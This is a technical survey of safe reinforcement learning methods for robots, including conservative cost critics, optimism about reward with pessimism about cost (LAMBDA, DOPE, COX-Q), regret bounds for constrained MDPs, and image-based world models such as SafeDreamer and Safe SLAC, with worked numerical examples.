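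Suppose a robot can choose among three actions that all have a true future cost of 10. The critic's estimate for each is too low by 3, correct, or too high by 3, independently and with equal probability. The robot picks the action with the lowest estimate, which averages 8. If that value becomes the target for the previous state, where the robot again chooses among three noisy estimates, the average falls to 6. Without discounting or new data, the average would reach zero after five steps.

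In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that underestimated costs explain many violations during training. When a policy exceeds its budget, the algorithm changes the policy to lower the critic's estimate, and so favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. They measured the critic's error in PID Lagrangian and in constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the size of each policy update. They compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently underestimated cost in several environments.

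These errors can persist even with perfect dynamics, so a penalty on model uncertainty won't necessarily remove them.

### Cautious critics without a world model

Conservative Safety Critics, MICE and COX-Q all raise the critic's cost estimate. They are model-free, so they cannot base their caution on disagreement between predicted paths.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, compare the current policy with the recorded data. Their critic estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode. Besides the usual squared error, its training loss contains the term

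$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q_c(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q_c(s,a)\Big).$$

Minimising this term raises the estimates for actions that the policy chooses more often than they appear in the data, and lowers them for actions it chooses less often. If the critic could fit every action exactly, each update would shift an action's target by $\alpha(\pi/\pi_D-1)$, where $\pi$ is the action's probability under the policy and $\pi_D$ is its share of the data. Suppose action A makes up 80% of the data and action B 20%, while the policy chooses them 40% and 60% of the time. The shift is then $-0.5\alpha$ for A and $+2\alpha$ for B, or $+\alpha$ on average under the policy.

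The estimate is therefore higher on average, but it can be too low for a familiar action. Both expectations use states from the data, so the term raises the critic's cost estimates for unfamiliar actions in known places but does not directly address places the robot has never visited.

Before acting, the robot draws an action from its policy and checks that the critic's estimate is below a threshold. If it isn't, the robot draws again, up to 100 times, and otherwise takes the action with the lowest estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability of failure after each update, which holds with high probability:

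$$\Pr(\text{failure})\;\le\;\chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}-\Delta\right).$$

The designer sets the allowed probability $\chi$ and the limit $\delta$ on the size of a policy update. $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\epsilon_C$ is the largest effect of the new policy's actions on expected cost in any state, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates such effects. If $\gamma=0.99$ and both $\delta$ and $\epsilon_C$ are 0.01, the fraction inside the brackets is 0.14. The factor in front raises this to 14, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if $\Delta$ is about 0.14, or 14 times $\epsilon_C$. The agent can't measure $\Delta$ because it doesn't know the true costs.

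In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, robots trained with the conservative critic reached a failure rate near zero early in training, while those trained with CPO or a method with an ensemble of critics took longer to get there. Even with the allowed failure probability set to zero, the robots failed quite often at first. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures to the critic's early errors, and note that an agent that learns only from observed failures must fail a few times.

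MICE, the method that Gao's group proposes, remembers past accidents instead. It stores unsafe states that the previous policy visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. For a distance $l$ between two compressed states, the similarity is $0.001/(l^2+0.001)$, which is 1 for identical states and 0.09 at a distance of 0.1. The extra cost is the square root of the summed similarities to the nearest stored states. The critic then learns from the target

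$$c+w\,c^{I}+\gamma\,Q_c(\text{next state and action}),$$

where $c^I$ is the extra cost, after normalisation, and $w$ its weight. When the critic's estimate is below the cost of real episodes, $w$ rises, and when it is above, $w$ falls. The update also multiplies $w$ by $\gamma^n$ after $n$ updates. This helps the critic converge, but it also drives the weight towards zero, even if the critic still underestimates cost.

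Gao and colleagues report that MICE significantly reduces violations and earns about as much reward as the methods they compared it with. But its memory contains only past accidents, so it offers no protection from kinds of hazard the robot has never encountered.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, which trains five cost critics. Each critic predicts many quantiles of the total future cost instead of one average. To make the cost estimate more pessimistic, COX-Q pools all the predicted values, drops the lowest ones and averages the rest. For example, if the pool contains six zeros and the values 5, 5, 10 and 20, the average is 4, and dropping two zeros raises it to 5.

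If all the critics predict zero cost for a hazard, truncation adds no caution, because the values left in the pool are also zero. Truncation also raises cost estimates in response to randomness in the environment. If a route has a 60% chance of no cost, dropping the zeros overstates its expected cost, however much data the agent has.

Li and colleagues truncated the cost estimates only on tasks where a robot must stay below a speed limit. The final policies incurred almost no cost there, although the text gives a budget of 5 and the list of settings gives 25. This is consistent with an overestimated cost, but returns were still high. On navigation tasks, where costs and large rewards are rare, truncation could suppress learning. Li and colleagues instead used an upper estimate based on the costlier outcomes.

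With this estimate, the critic's bias on the navigation tasks approached zero by the end of training, while the other methods were too cautious or unstable. Early in training, COX-Q also underestimated cost and exceeded its budget. Removing its exploration rule made little difference on these tasks, and Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost was the larger problem. They also warn that pooling may make the five critics too similar and so reduce their disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

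### Penalising states before failure is unavoidable

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if failure hasn't happened yet but no action can prevent it, as when a car is travelling too fast to stop before hitting a pedestrian. Their method, SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimization), assumes that failure follows within $H^*$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state, so a short prediction is enough to detect such a state.

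SMBPO has no cost budget. It treats a failure as permanent and gives a reward of $-C$ on every later step, with

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With deterministic dynamics, this is enough to make every action that leads to failure worse than every safe one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ has to exceed 0.11 when failure follows within 10 steps, and 1.73 when it can take 100. The penalty has to be larger in the second case because the agent can collect more reward before it fails.

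With a learned model, Thomas and his co-authors put the worst dynamics inside the critic's update:

$$Q(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\;\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

$\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of next states that the models consider possible, and $\tilde r$ is the reward with the failure penalty. Taking the minimum value over this set is the reward critic's counterpart of taking the highest predicted cost at each step, because the minimum can come from a different model each time. If the set always contains the true next state, $Q$ never overestimates the true value. Then, in any state where at least one action has a $Q$ value of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ or more, the action with the highest $Q$ value is safe.

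The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested replaces the minimum with an average over the models and draws a random model at each predicted step. They found that the average worked better, though they give no figures for this comparison, and suggest that the minimum was too conservative and harmed exploration. Their algorithm still takes the lower of two critics' values, which guards against errors in the critics.

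On four simulated robots that must not fall or hit their heads, SMBPO had far fewer violations (here, failures that end an episode) than several model-free safe methods, and its returns were similar or better. Without the failure penalty, the same algorithm had more violations than SMBPO. Increasing the penalty $C$ reduced violations further but slowed learning. These gains come from the penalty and from looking ahead, since the tested version no longer assumes the worst about the dynamics.

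None of these experiments compares all three placements on the same task with the same models. The comparison of the minimum with the average comes closest, but it tests worst-case against average dynamics. The test with an ensemble of critics compares two forms of caution within the critic. The same choice of placement arises in research on exploration. According to *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the algorithm UCRL2 searches a set of plausible dynamics for the most favourable one, while UCBVI adds a bonus to the value estimate.

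### Counting the same uncertainty twice

An agent could apply caution in several places, for example by raising the cost of each step and then the critic's estimate as well. Whether this counts the same uncertainty twice depends on how the models disagree. In one possible case, model A predicts three collisions, the other two models predict none, and the agent trains one critic on each model.

| Where the agent adds one standard deviation | Estimated cost |
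|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.0 |
| At each step | 2.4 |
| To the critics' average | 2.4 |
| In both places | 3.8 |

Either correction alone gives an estimate of 2.4 collisions. Together they give 3.8, but a three-step route allows at most three. The second correction adds no new information and has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight.

In the original example, where the models disagree only about timing, the critics all learn the same total. Their standard deviation is therefore zero, and adding it leaves the combined estimate at 2.4. The caution at each step is already excessive in this example.

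Using caution in both the dynamics and the critic is justified when each corrects a different error. If the dynamics networks all make the same predictions but the critic underestimates cost because the policy favours actions with low estimates, a penalty on model disagreement is zero and only caution in the critic can help. A designer can separate the two errors by training all the critics on the same predicted episodes. Any disagreement between the critics then comes from the critics themselves, so adding it to a penalty on the dynamics does not count the same error twice.

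## Optimism about reward combined with pessimism about cost

Models that predict different costs usually predict different rewards too, so the agent also has to decide which reward to expect. LAMBDA, the image-based agent by As and colleagues, assumes the best plausible reward and the worst plausible cost. Treating the two differently makes sense because mistakes about reward and cost have different consequences. An agent that overestimates the reward of a route tries it, earns less than it expected and corrects its model after one mediocre episode. If it underestimates the reward, it avoids the route and never collects the data that would show the mistake. An agent that underestimates a cost can also correct its model from experience, but only after real harm has occurred.

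As et al. argue that optimism alone easily leads to dangerous behaviour, while pessimism alone can leave the agent exploring too little. They conjecture that combining the two is beneficial, then test this.

### LAMBDA's constrained problem

Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of environment models that are plausible given the data. LAMBDA aims to solve

$$\max_\pi\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\;J(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p'\in\mathcal P}\;J_c(\pi,p')\le d,$$

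where $J(\pi,p)$ and $J_c(\pi,p')$ are the total reward and cost of policy $\pi$ under the given model. If the true environment is in $\mathcal P$, any policy that meets this constraint also meets the real one. As and colleagues assume that it is.

The models $p$ and $p'$ can differ. In this invented example, five models make predictions for a new route across an unfamiliar floor, and the cost budget is 15.

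| | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 9 |
| Model 2 (good grip) | 75 | 6 |
| Model 3 (poor grip) | 50 | 13 |
| Model 4 | 66 | 8 |
| Model 5 | 54 | 10 |
| Average | 61 | 9.2 |
| LAMBDA's estimate | 75 | 13 |

No model predicts both a reward of 75 and a cost of 13, since good grip makes the robot both faster and safer. Combining the two estimates is still useful. If a familiar route earns 65 at a cost of 9, an agent that averaged the models' predictions would keep using it, because the new route's average reward is only 61. LAMBDA would try the new route, because it might earn 75 and no model predicts a cost above the budget of 15. If Model 3 is correct, the robot earns 15 less than it would on the familiar route for one episode, but stays within its budget. With a budget of 12, LAMBDA would reject the new route because its cost could reach 13.

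### The sampling algorithm

LAMBDA can't search every plausible model, so it draws a few from SWAG, the Gaussian distribution over network weights:

1. Start from a latent state that the world model inferred from recorded images.
2. Draw $N=5$ posterior samples, each a complete world model.
3. In each model, run the same policy from that state for 15 predicted steps.
4. Score each predicted sequence with the reward critic and, separately, with the cost critic. The scores combine the predicted rewards or costs with the critic's estimate of what follows.
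5. Keep the highest reward score and the highest cost score.

The agent trains its policy and its critics on these two numbers. The cost critic learns from the highest of five scores, so it is also pessimistic, and it estimates the cost of everything after the 15 predicted steps. The worst case can therefore come from different models in different parts of an episode, which makes LAMBDA more cautious than an agent that picks one worst model for the whole episode.

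The algorithm draws only one random sequence from each model, so the maximum also depends on chance. In the narrow passage, where a collision costs 50, the expected cost is 8.3 if all five models agree that the probability of a collision is one in six. But there is a 60% chance that at least one of the five sequences contains a collision, which makes the maximum 50. Otherwise it is 0, so it averages 30. More data would not reduce this overestimate, because it comes from aleatoric uncertainty. The effect is probably smaller in practice, since the critics smooth out some of the randomness.

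### How often the highest of five samples is high enough

Without that luck, each model would give its exact expected cost. If the true cost behaves like one more independent draw from the posterior, it and the five sampled costs are each equally likely to be the largest. The true cost then exceeds all five samples with probability $1/(N+1)=1/6$, so the bound holds about 83% of the time.

| Posterior samples | Bound holds, correct posterior | Bound holds, posterior half as wide as it should be |
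|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 71% |
| 19 | 95% | 81% |

The last column assumes Gaussian costs and a posterior with the correct centre but half the correct standard deviation. Drawing more samples helps, but 19 samples from the narrow posterior still do slightly worse than 5 from the correct one. More samples don't help if they all miss the same hazard. SWAG's samples all lie close to a single training run, so they could be too narrowly spread and could all miss the same hazard.

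### Comparison with averaging

To test their conjecture, As and colleagues trained a "greedy" version of LAMBDA that averages the predicted trajectories of five sampled models. They compared it with LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks and reported the results as learning curves, not a table. LAMBDA generally solved the tasks with more reward and less data, and As and colleagues say it also found safer policies. The greedy version failed to solve PointButton1, in which a simple robot has to reach the correct button while avoiding hazards.

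This comparison changes both the reward and cost estimates, so it can't show which change helped. The failure on PointButton1 looks like too little exploration, which would suggest that optimism about reward helped. Testing that would take two more versions, one optimistic about reward with average costs and one pessimistic about cost with average rewards. Averaging trajectories may also be a weak baseline, because the average position can miss a hazard that one model predicts. It can also produce a false collision when two models place the robot on opposite sides of an obstacle and the average is inside it.

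In another experiment, As and colleagues removed the cost constraint but kept the optimism about reward. On PointButton1 and two navigation tasks, LAMBDA earned as much reward as this unconstrained version, and its final policy stayed within the cost budget. Pessimism about cost therefore did not noticeably reduce the final reward on those tasks.

### Measuring what safety costs

Theory for environments with few states can say how much reward an agent gives up while it learns. The standard measure is regret, the total shortfall over $K$ episodes compared with $\pi^*$, the best policy that keeps within the budget:

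$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)\big].$$

An agent that earns 2 points less than $\pi^*$ in each of 1,000 episodes has a regret of 2,000. For the algorithms below, regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$. Four times as many episodes only double the regret, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Constraint violations can also be totalled over episodes, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) distinguishes two ways to do so. The first sums $J_c(\pi_k)-d$, the difference between each policy's expected cost and the budget, so episodes under budget offset episodes over it. If the budget is 25 and an agent alternates between policies with costs of 45 and 5, this total returns to zero after every two episodes. The second, stricter total counts only the excesses, so it grows by 20 every two episodes.

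Efroni and colleagues' algorithm OptCMDP is optimistic about both reward and cost. It estimates each quantity from visit counts, puts a confidence interval around it and plans with the lowest plausible costs. As long as the intervals contain the true values, this never excludes $\pi^*$. OptCMDP doesn't require a known safe policy, only that one exists. It allows violations during learning, but Efroni and colleagues prove that the total violation grows no faster than about $\sqrt K$, even when safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. They also analyse versions with a Lagrange multiplier, which need less computation, but for those they could bound only the total that allows such offsetting.

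### Avoiding violations from the first episode

An agent with no prior information can't avoid violations, so the stricter algorithms assume that it starts with a safe baseline policy and the value of that policy's expected cost, $d_b$, which is below $d$. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) introduced OptPess-LP, which combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. With high probability, it never uses a policy that violates the constraint, and its regret still grows as $\sqrt K$.

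However, when Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP, it kept to its baseline policy for very long periods because its cost estimates were so high. Their own algorithm, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), adds more optimism. For a state and action, let $\beta$ be the uncertainty in the immediate reward or cost and $b$ the uncertainty in the transition probabilities. Both shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. With $H$ steps per episode and rewards and costs between 0 and 1, DOPE plans with

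$$\tilde c=\hat c+\beta+H\,b,\qquad \tilde r=\hat r+\frac{3H}{d-d_b}\,\beta+\frac{H^2}{d-d_b}\,b .$$

DOPE's second kind of optimism is about the dynamics. It picks the most favourable transition probabilities within its confidence set and uses them to predict both reward and cost, but the penalty $Hb$ is large enough to cover the error in predicted cost caused by their difference from the true probabilities.

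For transition uncertainty, the reward bonus is $H/(d-d_b)$ times the cost penalty. One of Bura and colleagues' test problems shows why. A device streams media for $H=10$ steps and may use a fast but costly connection for an average of at most $d=5$ steps. The baseline policy uses it for $d_b=1$. Suppose transition uncertainty adds 0.8 to every policy's estimated cost. If the best policy costs exactly 5, its estimated cost is 5.8, so the constraint excludes it.

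A mixture is still acceptable. If the agent runs the baseline policy in a random 20% of episodes and the best policy in the rest, the estimated cost is $0.8\times5.8+0.2\times1.8=5$. The mixture can lose at most 20% of the maximum reward of 10, or 2 points, and the bonus is $10/4\times0.8=2$. The mixture's optimistic reward estimate is therefore at least the best policy's true reward, so excluding the best policy doesn't stop the agent from exploring. A baseline with a cost closer to the budget needs a larger bonus. With $d_b=4$, the bonus would be ten times the penalty.

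LAMBDA takes the highest of five scores for both reward and cost, however close the agent is to its cost budget.

DOPE has to wait before it can explore at all. At first the penalties are so large that no policy meets the constraint, and the agent runs the baseline policy for a number of episodes proportional to

$$\frac{S^2AH^4}{(d-d_b)^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this is about 550,000 for the streaming problem, which has 21 states. For Bura and colleagues' other main test, with three states and six steps, it is about 4,000. Halving the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget makes the wait four times as long.

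In both tests, DOPE and OptPess-LP had no violations, and DOPE had much lower regret. OptCMDP learned the streaming task fastest but violated the constraint heavily. DOPE's regret was slightly lower with a less conservative baseline policy.

### A smaller penalty for the same guarantee

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025; a different Yu from MOPO's) reduces DOPE's penalty further. DOPE's factor of $H$ comes from assuming that any mispredicted step could change the future cost by the maximum amount, much like the large $\beta$ in CAP's theory. That can't be true of every step, because the total cost of an episode is at most $H$. Yu and colleagues use a version of the law of total variance to show that the variances of future cost sum to at most $2H^2$ over an episode, whereas bounding each step separately would give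 $H^3$.

Their algorithm, DOPE+, can therefore replace the factor $2H$ in front of the transition uncertainty with $8\sqrt H$, plus other terms. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with $K$.

| Algorithm | Needs a known safe policy? | Regret | Violations during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | No | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | Allowed; total excess grows at most as $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ |
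| OptPess-LP | Yes | $\dfrac{H^3}{d-d_b}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | None |
| DOPE | Yes | $\dfrac{H^3}{d-d_b}\,S\sqrt{AK}$ | None |
| DOPE+ | Yes | $\dfrac{H^{2.5}}{d-d_b}\,S\sqrt{AK}$ | None |

All these statements hold with high probability and concern each policy's expected cost. Even without a constraint, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$. If the gap $d-d_b$ is a fixed fraction of $H$, the DOPE+ bound exceeds this limit by a factor of about $\sqrt S$.

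Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a three-state problem with 30 steps per episode. Over 200,000 episodes and five runs, DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm violated the constraint. But one of the additional terms contains the constant $10^4H^2S^2$, divided by the number of visits. With three states and 30 steps, this term alone adds more than 400 to the predicted cost of every step even after 200,000 visits, although a whole episode can't cost more than 30. The experiment presumably used smaller constants, so it is better evidence for the design of DOPE+ than for its guarantee.

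LAMBDA falls outside this theory because it has no safe baseline policy and nobody has shown that its five samples contain the true dynamics. As and colleagues leave safety during learning as an open problem. SOOPER, like DOPE, starts from a known safe policy.

### COX-Q's exploration rule

COX-Q, the model-free method by Li and colleagues, explores with optimism but without a world model. Its uncertainty estimate is the disagreement among its critics. It has one policy that it intends to deploy and derives a second from it for collecting data, by shifting each action in a promising direction:

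$$\text{exploratory action}=\text{usual action}+\eta\,\Sigma\,g .$$

Here $g$ is the direction, $\eta$ the length of the shift, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the policy's own random variation, so the shift is larger where the policy already varies more. (The formula gives the average action, and the robot adds its usual random variation.)

The direction $g$ depends on the critics' average cost estimate. If that estimate is within the budget, $g$ points towards higher optimistic reward, which is the critics' average reward estimate plus a multiple of their standard deviation. If it is over the budget, COX-Q uses the Lagrange multiplier to trade off higher reward against lower cost. When the resulting direction would raise the cost or lower the reward, COX-Q replaces it with the nearest direction that does neither. The cost estimate in this step is also optimistic, because it subtracts a multiple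 of the standard deviation.

COX-Q limits the risk by capping the length $\eta$ of the shift. For example, if the budget is 10, the average cost estimate is 7 and the direction adds 2 to the cost per unit of length, COX-Q shifts the action by at most 1.5 units. It does not shift the action if the estimate is already over the budget and the direction would raise it further. COX-Q also lowers the maximum length when the average cost of recent data exceeds the budget.

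COX-Q and LAMBDA therefore apply pessimism in different places. LAMBDA uses a pessimistic cost estimate to train the same policy that collects its data. COX-Q also trains its main policy on pessimistic cost estimates, but it limits exploration using the critics' average estimate. This leaves no safety margin if all the critics underestimate the cost. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the exploration limit can't control costs early in training, when the critics are unreliable.

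They tested the rule on simulated driving, with a cost limit close to zero. The version of ORAC they used has the same kind of critics and also explores optimistically, but it doesn't limit the cost of exploration. CAL learns conservative cost estimates and doesn't explore optimistically. They trained each method for 512,000 steps and then tested it on 2,000 episodes per scenario.

| | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
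|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe events in training: CAL | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 |
| Unsafe events in training: ORAC | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 |
| Unsafe events in training: COX-Q | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 |
| Collisions in testing: CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 |
| Collisions in testing: ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 |
| Collisions in testing: COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many unsafe events as ORAC in training, and about as many collisions or fewer in testing. ORAC's final overtaking policy also ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 episodes, while COX-Q's never did. COX-Q had more unsafe events than CAL in training but fewer collisions afterwards, although its different critics may partly explain this. Li and colleagues trained each method only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

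The rule matters most when higher reward and lower cost require opposite actions. On the navigation tasks, where it made little difference, the two goals conflicted less than 10% of the time during the first 200,000 steps.

### Does optimism push the agent to the edge of safety?

Optimism raises the estimated reward most where the models disagree, and the models often disagree about cost in the same places. The agent therefore tends to choose policies whose safety depends most on the pessimistic estimate. Since reward often increases with risk, the chosen policy also tends to have an estimated cost right at the budget, so it can violate the constraint if the pessimistic estimate is still below the true cost.

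The reward bonus doesn't endanger safety in DOPE because it is not part of the constraint. Even an enormous bonus can only change which of the acceptable policies the agent picks. DOPE's confidence set also covers all policies at once, so if the true transition probabilities and costs are within their bounds, every policy that meets the constraint is safe, however many policies the agent searches through.

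LAMBDA's five samples don't give this protection. Suppose ten routes truly cost slightly more than the budget, and the pessimistic estimate for each is too low with probability 1/6, independently. The chance that at least one route passes as safe is 84%. If the agent is also optimistic about that route's reward, it will probably take it. Real errors are not independent, because the routes share five models, but the 83% chance that a single estimate is not too low is still a poor guide to the safety of the policy that the agent finally picks.

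LAMBDA also enforces its constraint through a Lagrange multiplier, which doesn't strictly exclude any policy. While the multiplier is too low, an overestimated reward can outweigh a predicted excess cost, so the agent may violate the constraint even when its cost estimate is correct.

With more data, the bonus and the penalty both shrink, and the true cost of the chosen policy can rise towards the budget. On tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q's training costs levelled off near the budget in this way.

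## Safe agents that learn world models from images

LAMBDA predicts reward and cost from camera images alone. A single image leaves out much of what affects safety, such as hazards behind the robot or hidden by other objects, and how fast things are moving. The agent therefore infers a latent state from all the images and actions so far, and predicts how that state will change. PlaNet, Dreamer and LAMBDA all do this with a recurrent state-space model (RSSM).

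### One image through the model

The latent state of an RSSM has a deterministic part $h_t$, which works as a memory, and a random part $z_t$, which the model samples from a distribution. Suppose a robot sees a hazard on its left and turns right, so that the hazard leaves the picture. The model processes the next image $x_t$ in four steps:

1. **Remember.** A network combines the previous latent state with the last action: $h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. The hazard's position can survive here although the camera no longer shows it.
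2. **Predict.** From $h_t$ alone, a second network predicts a distribution for the random part. A sample from it is $\hat z_t$.
3. **Encode.** An encoder looks at $h_t$ and the image together and produces a better-informed distribution, from which the model samples $z_t$.
4. **Decode.** Three further networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and the cost.

A 64×64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers. SafeDreamer, a later agent, compresses the new information in each image into 48 variables, each with 48 possible values.

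When the agent imagines the future, there is no image to encode, so the model skips the third step and uses $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$. It can repeat this for any number of steps. It needs only the reward and cost decoders, since the policy acts on latent states rather than images. The cost decoder also works from the latent state, so it cannot predict a collision with a hazard that the latent state omits.

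### The training loss

For SafeDreamer, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, train all these networks together on recorded sequences. The loss is

$$\sum_t\Big[-\ln p(x_t)-\ln p(r_t)-\ln p(c_t)+0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat z_t\big)+0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(z_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)\big)\Big],$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a decoder gave to what really happened.

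The first three terms are small when the decoders are right. If the robot hits something and the cost decoder had put the probability at 0.1, the cost term is 2.3. At 0.9 it would have been 0.1. (Collisions are rare in the data, so the cost decoder needs extra help, which the next section covers.)

The last two terms compare the distribution of $z_t$, which uses the image, with the prediction made without it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. If the encoder assigns a hazard a probability of 80% and the prediction assigned it 50%, the divergence is 0.19. If the prediction assigned it 10%, the divergence is 1.36. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the training algorithm treat a quantity as fixed. The term weighted 0.5 therefore moves the prediction towards the encoder, and the term weighted 0.1 moves the encoder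 towards what the model can predict. The second weight is smaller because an encoder under strong pressure to be predictable could discard information.

When Huang and colleagues removed the image term on a navigation task, reward rose more slowly and the cost failed to fall, even though the agent never needs the reconstructed images. Reward and cost are only two numbers per step, and they apparently gave the model too little information about where the hazards were. A larger random part $z_t$ also reduced the cost further on a harder version of the task. Both results suggest that safety depended on how much of the scene the latent state kept.

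### Learning from imagined episodes

LAMBDA starts an imagined episode from every latent state in a batch of recorded sequences. With 32 sequences of 50 steps, five posterior samples and 15 predicted steps, one update uses 120,000 predicted steps. LAMBDA makes 100 updates per real episode, so it trains on 12 million predicted steps for every 1,000 real ones. According to As and colleagues, a million simulator steps with their simplest robot would take about half an hour in real life, while the computation takes about 18 hours.

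Fifteen steps are too few to judge a policy, so two critics estimate the reward and cost that come afterwards. Each critic learns from a target called TD(λ). (Its λ is a mixing weight that has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier, so the formula below writes it as $m$.) For cost, the target at step $t$ is

$$C_t=\hat c_t+\gamma\big[(1-m)\,V_c(s_{t+1})+m\,C_{t+1}\big],\qquad C_H=V_c(s_H),$$

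where $\hat c_t$ is the predicted cost, $V_c$ the cost critic and $s_H$ the last imagined state.

Suppose the model predicts costs of 0, 0 and 1 over three steps, and the critic estimates future costs of 1, 1 and 2 after those steps. Without discounting, $m=0$ gives a target of 1 for the first state, because it uses the critic's estimate right after the first step. With $m=1$, the target is 3, the sum of the three predicted costs and the critic's final estimate. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer use $m=0.95$, which gives 2.8. Most of the information then comes from the world model, and the critic's current errors have less influence.

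The agent then trains its policy by differentiating through the world model. It computes how a small change in the current action would change the predicted cost several steps later, and uses this gradient to update the policy's weights.

To test how much this training matters, As and colleagues replaced the policy with the kind of planner that Liu and colleagues use, which has no critics. The planner used the same world model but did much worse. LAMBDA's policy typically turned on the spot until the goal came into view. For the planner, turning did not improve a plan's score if no reward appeared within that short plan.

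### The augmented Lagrangian in LAMBDA

A basic Lagrange multiplier takes time to rise after a policy becomes unsafe. LAMBDA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a reaction to the current excess. Let $\Delta=\hat J_c(\pi)-d$ be the predicted cost minus the budget. The agent maximises predicted reward minus the penalty

$$\Psi=\begin{cases}\lambda\Delta+\dfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \lambda+\mu\Delta\ge 0,\\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda^2}{2\mu} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

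and then updates the multiplier with $\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\lambda+\mu\Delta)$. The number $\mu$ sets the strength of the reaction and never decreases during training.

The slope of $\Psi$ is the rate at which the policy's penalty increases with cost. For $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=0.1$, the slope changes as follows.

| Predicted cost relative to the budget | Price, basic multiplier | Price, augmented Lagrangian |
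|---|---|---|
| 20 over | 1 | 3 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| 5 under | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 or more under | 1 | 0 |

The augmented version pushes harder against an unsafe policy and stops pushing once the policy is comfortably safe, even before $\lambda$ itself has changed.

LAMBDA penalizes constraint violations very weakly at first. As et al. list starting values of $10^{-6}$ for $\lambda$ and $5\times10^{-9}$ for $\mu$, so a policy that exceeds the budget by 20 initially incurs a penalty of about 0.00002. This is consistent with their remark that LAMBDA satisfies its constraints at the end of training but not during it.

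LAMBDA computes the estimate $\hat J_c$ by averaging the cost targets over the 15 steps of its imagined episodes, so errors in the world model affect $\lambda$. The estimate is also discounted. Each decision covers two simulator steps, so a policy that spreads a cost of 25 evenly over a long episode gets an estimate of about 10 with LAMBDA's discount factor of 0.995, and about 5 with a factor of 0.99. The discount factor therefore changes how strict the budget is in practice, which may be why As and colleagues recommend tuning it to improve constraint satisfaction on new tasks.

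### A goal hidden behind a box

LAMBDA stayed within its cost budget on all six Safety Gym tasks but failed to learn one of them, PointPush1, in which a robot has to push a box to a goal area. Its return on that task was only 0.3, compared with 18.8 on the basic navigation task. The version without a cost constraint also failed, so pessimism about cost was not the reason.

As and colleagues blame partial observability. The robot's camera faces the box, which hides the goal while the robot pushes. The model-free methods in their comparison avoided this problem because they used a simulated distance sensor that objects don't block. To test the explanation, As and colleagues made the box partly transparent and trained LAMBDA again, and it solved the task safely. The test is convincing because only visibility changed.

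It also shows a weakness of the latent state. Although $h_t$ could in principle store the goal's position from just before the box covered it, the model did not retain that position well enough to be useful, and the same could happen with a hazard.

SafeDreamer later matched the reward of an unconstrained agent on a version of this task, with almost no safety cost. But Huang and colleagues rearranged the cameras and added a rear view, so their result doesn't show that the newer world model is better at remembering hidden objects.

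### Safe SLAC: a latent state without imagined episodes

An agent can also use a world model only to encode its images. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) do this with Safe SLAC in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*. Its model is similar to an RSSM, but both parts of its latent state are random. The model learns to predict the next image, reward and cost, and this training shapes the latent state. The critics and the policy then learn from recorded transitions, using the latent state as input. Safe SLAC does not generate imagined episodes or sample alternative models.

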